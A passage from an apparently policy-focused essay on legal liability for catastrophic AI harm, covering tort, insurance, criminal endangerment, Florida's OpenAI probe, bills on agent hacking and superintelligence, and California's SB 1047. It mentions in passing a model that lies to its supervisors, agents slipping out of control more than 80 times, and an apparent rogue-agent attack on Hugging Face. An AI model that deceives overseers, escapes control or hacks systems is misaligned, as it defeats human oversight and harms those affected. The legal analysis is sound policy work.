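Companies could also prevent the small accidents without removing the larger danger. For example, a developer might train its model not to lie to patients without stopping it from lying to its supervisors. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil admits that the prospect of liability could encourage this. He relies on the last part of his formula to discourage it, since a court would award less for injuries that have little to do with the larger danger. But jurors would then have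 to estimate how much a precaution against one kind of accident would reduce the risk of another that has never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts would easily find injuries closely related to extinction, or that developers would learn much from such an indirect signal.

Events since 2024 give Weil's side some support. OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which suggests that at least some failures give warning. But Weil's proposal needs a plaintiff, and many of those incidents may have caused no loss that anyone could sue over.

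### Jurors who have to guess the probability

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Weil replies that jurors already put a dollar value on pain and suffering, and that they would hear expert witnesses from both sides. They could also use evaluations of whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to try. He thinks jurors need only be roughly right on average, because a developer will respond to the award it expects.

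This would be a better answer if companies could pay any amount. If juries' estimates ranged from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, awards in the earlier example would range from $800 billion to $80 trillion. A company worth $965 billion could pay the lowest award but only about 1% of the highest. Estimates that were too high would therefore not make up for estimates that were too low, and developers would pay too little on average even if juries were unbiased.

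### Useful models and concrete duties

A broad rule of strict liability could also discourage developers from offering useful things. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students becomes a competent hacker and steals someone's cryptocurrency. It seems wrong to make the developer pay just because its model taught the thief. A developer that had to pay might restrict the lessons for everyone, since it would bear the full cost of the theft but receive only part of the benefit of good teaching.

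In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes addressing this with grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular feature, and that a government could hardly subsidise each useful answer separately. He is right about everyday uses. His objection is weaker against a rule limited to a few extreme capabilities, although even a model good at hacking can help people defend their computers.

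Some people who want stronger AI safety rules think campaigning for strict liability is a mistake. They argue that it would be unfair to punish a developer regardless of the care it took, and that comparisons with dynamite fail because everyone agrees that dynamite is dangerous. They would rather turn good safety practices into specific legal duties and make the developer prove it met them. Courts have set standards for other complicated products, and legislators may find such duties easier to accept than liability without fault.

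The reply is that a duty helps only against dangers that someone already knows how to reduce, and Weil is mainly concerned with the others. Proving fault is also expensive. A person with a broken leg and $50,000 in losses could not afford a long dispute over how a developer trained its model, even if the developer had the burden of proof. Strict liability therefore has an advantage for small injuries. But the advocates of concrete duties have the better argument about existential danger, because a duty to run a test or secure a laboratory can apply before anyone is hurt.

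### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. According to Harvard College's (2026) advertisement for a talk he gave there in February, the required coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to buy a policy before deploying such a model. The insurer could inspect the developer's safety work, charge more for a riskier model or refuse to cover it, and a refusal would in practice stop the release.

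The market is far from able to do this. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies covered about $10 billion, enough to pay for roughly 1,000 deaths. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, writes that some major insurers have started excluding AI risks, while start-ups compete to cover them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the government ask insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

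Another difficulty is that public policy in California forbids companies to insure against punitive damages, as the state's supreme court confirmed in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999). A developer there could buy insurance for the victims' compensation but not for the much larger punitive award that Weil wants as a deterrent.

Nuclear power law offers one way to combine strict liability with insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Each plant now carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every American reactor contribute, and their liability is capped at a total of roughly $16 billion. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), noting that Congress had promised to take whatever action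 a larger disaster required.

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for what it calls "Critical AI Occurrences". The developer would be strictly liable, but only up to a cap, and victims could not sue anyone else, such as a business that used the model. Trout argues that this would reduce litigation and keep premiums affordable. The shared fund would be harder to copy because more than 90 American reactors can contribute to it, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers would each have to pay $40 billion to cover the hypothetical $200 billion attack.

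Weil rejects a cap on liability because it would remove any financial reason to prevent losses above the cap, which are the losses he cares about most. He also points out that regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nuclear operators get limited liability, but they also need a licence and have to accept government inspectors. A cap for AI developers without similar supervision would give them the same protection without most of the obligations.

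Trout proposes instead that, for losses too large for any insurer, the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on the risk it creates, as estimated by experts and the developers themselves. In the extinction example, the fee would be the expected loss of $80 billion. The government would collect it without needing a near miss, a jury or an award above the constitutional limits. But the experts would still have to agree on the probability, and developers would have a reason to give low estimates. Trout hopes to counter that incentive with a scoring system that rewards honesty. A developer that had publicly warned about extinction would also find a low estimate harder to defend.

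### Anthropic's disclosure about insurers

Anthropic's warning about insurers, in its October prospectus and again in the November amendment, matches much of what Weil argued. In the October version, Anthropic questioned the expertise and capacity of insurers, including the industry as a whole. It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

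Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers adds that the company has promised some business partners unlimited compensation for certain losses. Semafor reported in October 2025 that insurers could not offer AI companies enough cover for the risks they faced.

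The nonprofits quote the warning in their complaint. It is good evidence that victims of a catastrophe might go unpaid, but not that a catastrophe is likely, because insurers can lack the capacity to cover even a very improbable event if the loss would be large enough.

The disclosure could even help Anthropic resist strict liability. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold pump and valve makers liable for dangerous asbestos parts that other manufacturers had supplied for use with their products, partly because it doubted that they could insure against such unknowable risks. Anthropic could cite its own prospectus to make the same point about AI. A plaintiff would answer that Anthropic, unlike the pump makers, is being sued over something it builds itself. The plaintiff would add that if neither the company nor its insurers can pay for a disaster, the public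 is bearing the risk without having agreed to it.

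## Criminal charges for endangering the public

A larger damages award does little to deter a company that could never pay for a disaster, but its executives could still go to prison. Some criminal offences also punish people merely for creating a danger, so a prosecutor could bring charges before anyone dies. But the prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, under statutes that legislators wrote to deal with dangers such as guns, fires and gas leaks.

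### The case for prosecution

An executive who believes that building a more powerful model has a 10% or 25% chance of killing other people, and builds it without their consent, is taking a risk comparable to pulling the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, which has about a 17% chance of firing. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a Pennsylvania teenager held a revolver loaded with one bullet to a younger boy's side, pulled the trigger three times and killed him. He said he had not expected the gun to go off, but the state's supreme court upheld his murder conviction. An executive who had announced the odds beforehand would seem to have even less of an excuse.

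The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the moral version of this argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver when deciding whether to release a new model, because eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people at risk first.

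Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98^35).

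Häggström also concedes that a developer cannot ask everyone individually for consent, because a single objector could then veto any large engineering project. He wants democratic consent instead. A defendant could reply that elected governments know about the danger and have let the work continue. Häggström answers that real consent would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and he saw nothing like that in 2025.

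### Recklessness and the two offences

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a set of model criminal laws. The code has no force until a state adopts it, but many states have copied large parts. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, if doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

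Section 211.2 makes it a crime to recklessly endanger another person, and section 220.2 makes it a crime to risk a catastrophe. Both are misdemeanours punishable by up to one year in prison, a light sentence for risking everyone's life. Pennsylvania adopted both offences almost word for word, but with heavier penalties.

| | Reckless endangerment | Risking a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Any conduct | Using fire, explosives or other listed "dangerous means" |
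| Danger | Conduct "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury | Conduct creates a risk of catastrophe |
| State of mind | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| Longest sentence in Pennsylvania | 2 years | 7 years |

A company can commit these offences too. Under the Code, it is guilty if its board or a senior manager authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it, so a chief executive's beliefs and decisions could count as the company's own.

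Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, which has no general offence of reckless endangerment. A prosecutor in a state that does, such as Pennsylvania, would have to argue that work in California endangered people in Pennsylvania. Any threat to the whole world would meet that test, but by the same reasoning every state with such an offence could prosecute.

### What a warning proves about the danger

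Conscious disregard is the easiest element to prove with a developer's own words, but both offences also require a real danger. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not reckless endangerment, because the defendant must have an actual ability to cause harm. A gunman who wrongly thought the gun was loaded would have a guilty mind but would not have endangered anyone. Likewise, an executive's estimate of 25% would not be enough by itself to prove either offence.

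Such an estimate also usually describes AI development in general, while a criminal charge concerns one defendant's conduct. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a whole decade. A developer could accept that figure and still deny that any one of its training runs carried a substantial risk.

Jurors would have to be certain only that the chance of a catastrophe was substantial, not that one was coming. A very small chance might qualify when the possible harm is so large. Most people would call the taxi driver reckless for taking a 1% chance. But qualified witnesses could give the jury estimates ranging from almost zero to more than one in four, and a juror who found the lowest estimates reasonable would have to acquit.

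Timing is another difficulty, because a developer that plans to build superintelligence has not yet done the dangerous act, and Hubinger called the risk from current models low. The phrase "may place" helps prosecutors, and courts have accepted dangers that take years to appear. In *Commonwealth v. Cordoba* (2006), a Pennsylvania appeals court let prosecutors charge a man who had hidden his HIV infection from a sexual partner, but in that case the sex had already taken place. Prosecution would be harder in Tennessee and Texas, where the offence requires "imminent" danger. A charge of attempt would not help, since it normally requires an intention to cause the harm, and no developer is trying to cause extinction.

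A prosecutor would therefore have a stronger case against a company over a particular test of a model known to be dangerous than over its plans for the next decade. The Hugging Face attack is the obvious candidate, but it is hard to argue that breaking into an AI company's servers put anyone in danger of death. The offence of risking a catastrophe fits the attack slightly better, because it covers widespread damage as well as injury.

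### Whether AI counts as a dangerous means

The Code's list of dangerous means includes floods, collapsing buildings, poison gas and radioactive material, and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Read literally, that phrase covers an AI system that could shut down a power grid, even though software does not resemble the other means listed.

Defence lawyers would rely on the common rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to those already on it. Everything else on this list is a physical force or substance. The prosecution probably has the better argument on the wording, particularly in Pennsylvania, where judges must give criminal statutes their fair meaning instead of the narrowest one. The wording would be much harder to apply to a model that merely might lead to a more dangerous successor.

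Pennsylvania has applied the offence to people who kept a business open despite warnings. In *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005), its supreme court let catastrophe charges proceed against the owner of a Philadelphia pier and the operator of a nightclub on it. Prosecutors said both men had known the pier was failing before it collapsed in 2000, killing three people. The case is useful for prosecuting an AI developer because neither man had set a fire or released a poison. But the offence's listed causes include the collapse of a building, and the warnings the men received concerned one pier that was visibly giving way.

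### The defence that a careful developer lowers the total risk

A developer could admit that its work is dangerous and still argue that the risk is justified. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was not justified. The Code's official commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that is very likely to kill the patient, because the patient has no safer option. Some developers see their own position as similar, because they think the world is safer if they build AI too than if only their less careful rivals do.

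Some invented numbers show when this would be true. Suppose that other companies would create a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careful developer stopped work. If it continues, its own models add a 5% chance, but its safety research helps to reduce the risk from the others to 12%. Treating the two risks as independent, the total is

1 − (0.95 × 0.88) = 16.4%.

The developer has made everyone safer. But if its research reduces the risk from the others only to 18%, the total is

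1 − (0.95 × 0.82) = 22.1%,

and everyone would have been better off if it had stopped.

Nobody can measure a developer's effect on its rivals this precisely, and the effect could be harmful, since a strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The industry's history supports that worry. Häggström writes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought it would build AI more safely, and each added another company to the race. He compares their reasoning to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do worse by following their own interest than by cooperating.

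Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would bear the burden of proof. Uncertainty about what rivals would do weakens the developer's ethical defence, but it would help the developer at trial, where reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal.

The Code also has a defence for people who choose the lesser of two evils. Defendants who recklessly created the situation cannot use it against a charge of recklessness, and a prosecutor would argue that the developers had created the race themselves. Neither defence would help a company much if it took an avoidable shortcut, such as testing a hacking model in a badly secured sandbox, because the shortcut would not make anyone else's models safer.

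### Whether an unusual case could succeed

Some campaigners think a prosecution for endangerment would be highly unusual but winnable if the facts about AI became widely known and accepted. They start from conduct that clearly endangers people, such as fleeing the police with an unwilling passenger in the car, firing a gun into the air or building a bridge from poor materials. They argue that AI companies are doing similarly shoddy work on a safety-critical system. They would point to deaths that chatbots have already contributed to, and compare an AI agent to a dangerous pet that its owner fails to restrain.

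The campaigners also acknowledge that people with more legal knowledge are pessimistic. American law tends not to address speculative causes of death, and is better at preventing repeats of things that have already killed people. A chase in a van is plainly similar to a chase in a car, but a judge would have to decide whether training a model is similar enough to either. The campaigners suggest that another country, perhaps Canada, might be more receptive. Canada punishes common nuisance that endangers the public's lives or safety, but a prosecutor there would still have to identify an unlawful act or a failure to perform a legal duty.

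Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses a precedent for the comparison with a dangerous pet. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case, a woman's two large dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people and animals. Marjorie Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle the dogs and admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of murder, and the California Supreme Court later explained that this required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life. A prosecutor could compare the earlier incidents with the 80 occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents. The comparison is imperfect because Knoller's dogs had already bitten a person, she had an obvious precaution available, and her neighbour had died.

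A large company is also harder to convict than a dog owner. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, alleging that its executives had known of the design flaw and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. The prosecutor in that case had actual deaths and a defect that engineers could demonstrate, which is considerably more evidence than a prosecutor would have in a case about extinction.

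### Florida's criminal investigation

On 21 April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors had already read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The office demanded OpenAI's policies on threats of violence and on reporting possible crimes to the police, along with charts naming its executives and senior managers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility.

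Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI aided the gunman. In Florida, a person who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. But Just Security explains that aiding a crime generally requires the purpose of seeing it succeed, and that knowing a customer might misuse a service is not enough. Federal prosecutors met that standard against officers of Backpage, a website whose staff edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting them past its moderators. But four days into the trial, they dropped a case against FedEx over deliveries for illegal online pharmacies. FedEx had received warnings about the pharmacies but treated them like its other customers.

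OpenAI looks more like FedEx, because ChatGPT answers questions from hundreds of millions of people and nobody at the company appears to have wanted a shooting. The policies that Florida demanded could show that OpenAI knew about violent users, but knowledge alone does not prove purpose. Another Florida offence, closer to reckless endangerment, punishes anyone who exposes another person to injury through "culpable negligence", which Florida courts treat as close to recklessness. The maximum sentence is only 60 days if nobody is hurt. The company's warnings about extinction would add very little to either charge.

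Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, reports that in September Uthmeier proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. The proposal suggests that he sees gaps in existing law. On 29 September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the investigation as looking at "possible criminal charges". Florida is suing Altman personally in its civil case, but there is no known report that it has criminally charged him or OpenAI, or that any prosecutor has charged a frontier developer with endangering the public.

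### The Senate hearing and a bill on hacking by AI agents

On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Senators from both parties urged civil and criminal liability for developers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that people who make a product "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible for the damage it does. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

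Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal law had a role but that hacking statutes could be hard to use, because they require proof of intent and were written for human offenders. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of an AI trading agent that wrongly concludes that a form of market manipulation is legal and starts doing it. No human has knowingly broken the law, and the people who trained the agent were careless at worst. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same problem about the July attack on Hugging Face.

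Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to close this gap. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

The phrase "should have known" describes negligence, a much lower standard than the recklessness Hawley spoke of at the hearing. The lower standard would also make a developer's own warnings far more damaging to its defense. A company that had announced that its models could break into other people's computers could hardly deny knowing it, so the trial would be mostly about whether its precautions were reasonable. A jury could decide that using evidence about passwords, networks and monitoring. But the bill is about hacking, so it would address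 existential danger only indirectly, by punishing the kind of escape that might one day lead to something worse.

### Fair notice and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

People must be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned the trespass convictions of two civil rights protesters because a state court had unexpectedly widened the offence after they acted. A developer could argue that using an old endangerment statute against AI training would be just as unexpected. It could add that the federal government has encouraged the work. The day before the Senate hearing, President Trump described the White House accord with AI developers as "morally binding", which suggests that he did not consider their business a crime. Official silence can matter too. In the FedEx case, the judge had asked to hear from two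 federal agents who dealt with the company regularly and never told it to stop.

Congress could remove most of this objection by passing a specific ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate its prohibitions and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An early draft of California's SB 1047 relied instead on the familiar crime of perjury, for developers who lied about safety.

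Under such a law, prosecutors would have to show that a system had a forbidden ability, which experts could test, rather than prove how likely extinction was. That would make a conviction much easier to obtain than under the endangerment offences, and an executive's opinion about the risk of extinction would hardly matter.

The bill has its own problem with notice. It also bans "superintelligence precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems now in use. It covers people who develop, possess, fund or deploy such systems, and its criminal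 penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. The federal ban on private atomic weapons, by contrast, applies to people who act knowingly.

Reason is right that this is very broad. A frontier developer that uses its own models to build their successors would have fair warning, but a business that runs a capable model on its own computers might not realise it possessed anything illegal. Congress could fix this by limiting the crime to developers above a certain size, or by requiring a regulator to name the forbidden systems first.

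Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass in the Congress that ends in January 2027, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement. A narrower criminal law would be easier to obey, but Congress would have to define "recursive self-improvement", which the current bill uses once without defining it.

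## California's SB 1047: a statutory duty of care and its veto

In August 2024, two years before Sanders and Casar proposed prison terms for building superintelligence, California's legislature passed a much milder bill, SB 1047. It would have given developers of the largest models a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue those that failed. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

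Legislators can act on a warning more freely than judges can, because they don't need proof of a danger to regulate it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier developers warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", though the bill itself does not mention extinction.

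### The models and harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model until 2027 only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, would have become the developer of the resulting model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated both operation counts every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

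The developer's duty was to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if a human who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime;
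- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Extinction would count as mass casualties. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody would count only if it fit the last category. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer could have argued that an attacker would have got the same help from a textbook.

### The duties and the penalties

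Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the planned tests and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except further training and testing.

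Each year from 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor and send the attorney general a statement of compliance. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these safety rules. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. In the hypothetical biological attack, the most thorough safety programme cost $150 million more than the next best, so these penalties would not have persuaded a selfish developer to pay for it. The attorney general could also have sought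 damages, punitive damages and an injunction, but it is unclear from the text whose losses the damages would have covered.

The bill preserved all existing rights, so victims would have kept their ordinary negligence claims. It might also have helped the four nonprofits now suing AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law. They could have cited the bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm as the law the developers were breaking. The ban would have done little for their request to stop the developers from building better models, because it did not apply to training.

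### What the amendments changed

In August 2024, shortly before the final votes, legislators changed several of the provisions that mattered most for liability.

| | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid such a risk |
| Compliance statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
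| Civil penalties before harm | Available for violations in general | Available only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care matters a great deal for a company that says it does not fully understand its own models. Giving assurance means vouching for a result. A company whose own researchers say they have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence could hardly do that for a superintelligent model, however hard it tried. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, so the same company could comply by doing what a sensible developer would do, though for a dangerous enough model that might still mean not releasing it. Judges also have long experience with reasonable care from negligence cases.

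The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had objected strongly to the perjury clause. It argued that officers would be swearing to judgements about uncertain risks, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. The prediction is believable, since Anthropic's prospectus later had 93 pages of risk factors. But without the clause, the state lost the simplest way to punish an executive who lied about a model's safety.

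The attorney general could still have sought an injunction over any violation before anyone was hurt. The final text dropped the earlier version's express mention of orders to shut down or delete a model, but its general wording would probably have let a judge order a shutdown anyway.

### What a developer's own documents would have proved

A jury in an ordinary negligence case can disregard a company's own safety protocol. SB 1047 would have required the developer to carry out its protocol as written. If a company promised to test for biological risks and skipped the test, the attorney general could have asked for an injunction on that ground alone, without arguing about what other developers do.

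The protocol would also have affected whether a court found that a developer had taken reasonable care. The court would have had to consider the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with an excellent protocol would have had a strong defence after a disaster, but no safe harbour (a rule that protects a company once it has taken listed steps).

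The last consideration would have eased a problem that Ramakrishnan concedes in negligence law, because a company that avoided looking for dangers would have weakened its own defence. Comparing a developer with its competitors is a less satisfactory test, because there are only a few frontier developers and all of them might have poor protocols. But a court could still have found all of them careless, as one did with tugboat owners whose boats carried no radios.

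The compliance statement would have been an unusually useful warning. The developer would have had to assess in it what critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that its own protocol would fail to prevent them. Unlike Amodei's 25% figure, the statement would have come from the company, concerned one model, been signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and gone to a law enforcement officer.

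That would also have given the company good reason to choose its words carefully. If it described the risk as high, it would come close to admitting that it should not have released the model, but if it described the risk as low, the attorney general could ask how that fit with the chief executive's speeches. An honest company might have had a good answer, since Hubinger also thinks the risk from current models is low. The annual audit would have given the state some way to check.

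### The case for the bill

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, thought governments usually regulate technology too late. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig gave the bill its best-known academic support. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that developers would not need a licence or a regulator's permission, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable even after a catastrophe. Large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same precautions, but the professors did not think promises were enough when companies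 had "such massive incentives to do otherwise".

They also argued that if the dangers were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them. This argument is convincing for damages, because nobody can win damages for a catastrophe that never happens. It is less convincing for the rest of the bill, because a developer would have had to pay for audits, records and annual reviews whether or not the danger was real, and might have faced an injunction over a risk that never led to harm.

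### Open models and misuse by other people

Critics worried most about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She also thought the shutdown requirement would deter companies from releasing open models, on which universities and small firms depend. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, feared that developers would keep their best models closed and that large companies would become even more dominant.

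The bill's final text partly addressed this objection. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall a model from other people's computers. A company that spent enough on fine-tuning would have taken over responsibility for its version. The original developer would still have had to consider, before release, whether others could modify the model to cause critical harm.

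That last duty would have been a real burden, since a criminal can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the developer cannot prevent this once the model is public. The bill's definition of a modified copy, read literally, included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a judge would have had to decide how far the developer was responsible for cheaper changes.

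The critics were therefore right that the bill would have made some open releases legally risky. Whether that counts against the bill depends on the model. The bill was meant to discourage releasing a model if cheap modifications would let an amateur use it to make a pathogen. The harm from a model modified to write slightly better phishing emails would fall far below the bill's thresholds.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued against relying on California because a developer could publish the same open model in another state and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed to make weapons. Such controls would help against a biological attack but not against a cyberattack, which requires only a computer.

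### Innovation, speculative harm and federal authority

Opponents disagreed about which companies would bear the burden. Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill would cover start-ups, because some already raised more than $100 million for training and computing use was growing about fourfold a year. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that only a few large companies might have to comply, and that those companies would then gain influence over their regulators.

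Several critics predicted that developers would leave California. Bengio and colleagues thought this absurd for companies that wanted to sell in what was then the world's fifth-largest economy, since the bill would apply wherever they had their headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text did not require any connection with California, and so invited a constitutional challenge, and that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union. The European example shows that companies sometimes give up a large market for a while, but not that they would have moved their engineers.

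Lofgren and Eshoo also objected that the bill concentrated on "speculative misuse" while AI was already helping people run scams and make non-consensual pornography. They thought the tests and standards developers would need in order to comply were badly underdeveloped. This was a strong criticism in 2024. That August, Anthropic predicted that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. OpenAI's report on biological threats in June 2026 and the Hugging Face attack a month later have made misuse and escapes much less speculative, although neither is direct evidence about extinction.

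OpenAI (2024) argued mainly for federal authority. It said that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have expertise California does not, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American developers down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) likewise called the bill premature and thought it would duplicate federal work. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and cited endorsements from a retired general and a former assistant secretary of defence, according to a copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki. The federal argument would have been more persuasive if Congress had been close to passing its own law, but Bengio and colleagues described Congress as gridlocked.

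### Whether companies that warned of extinction opposed liability for it

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A year later OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta also opposed the bill, which was consistent with Zuckerberg having played down the danger. The company warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

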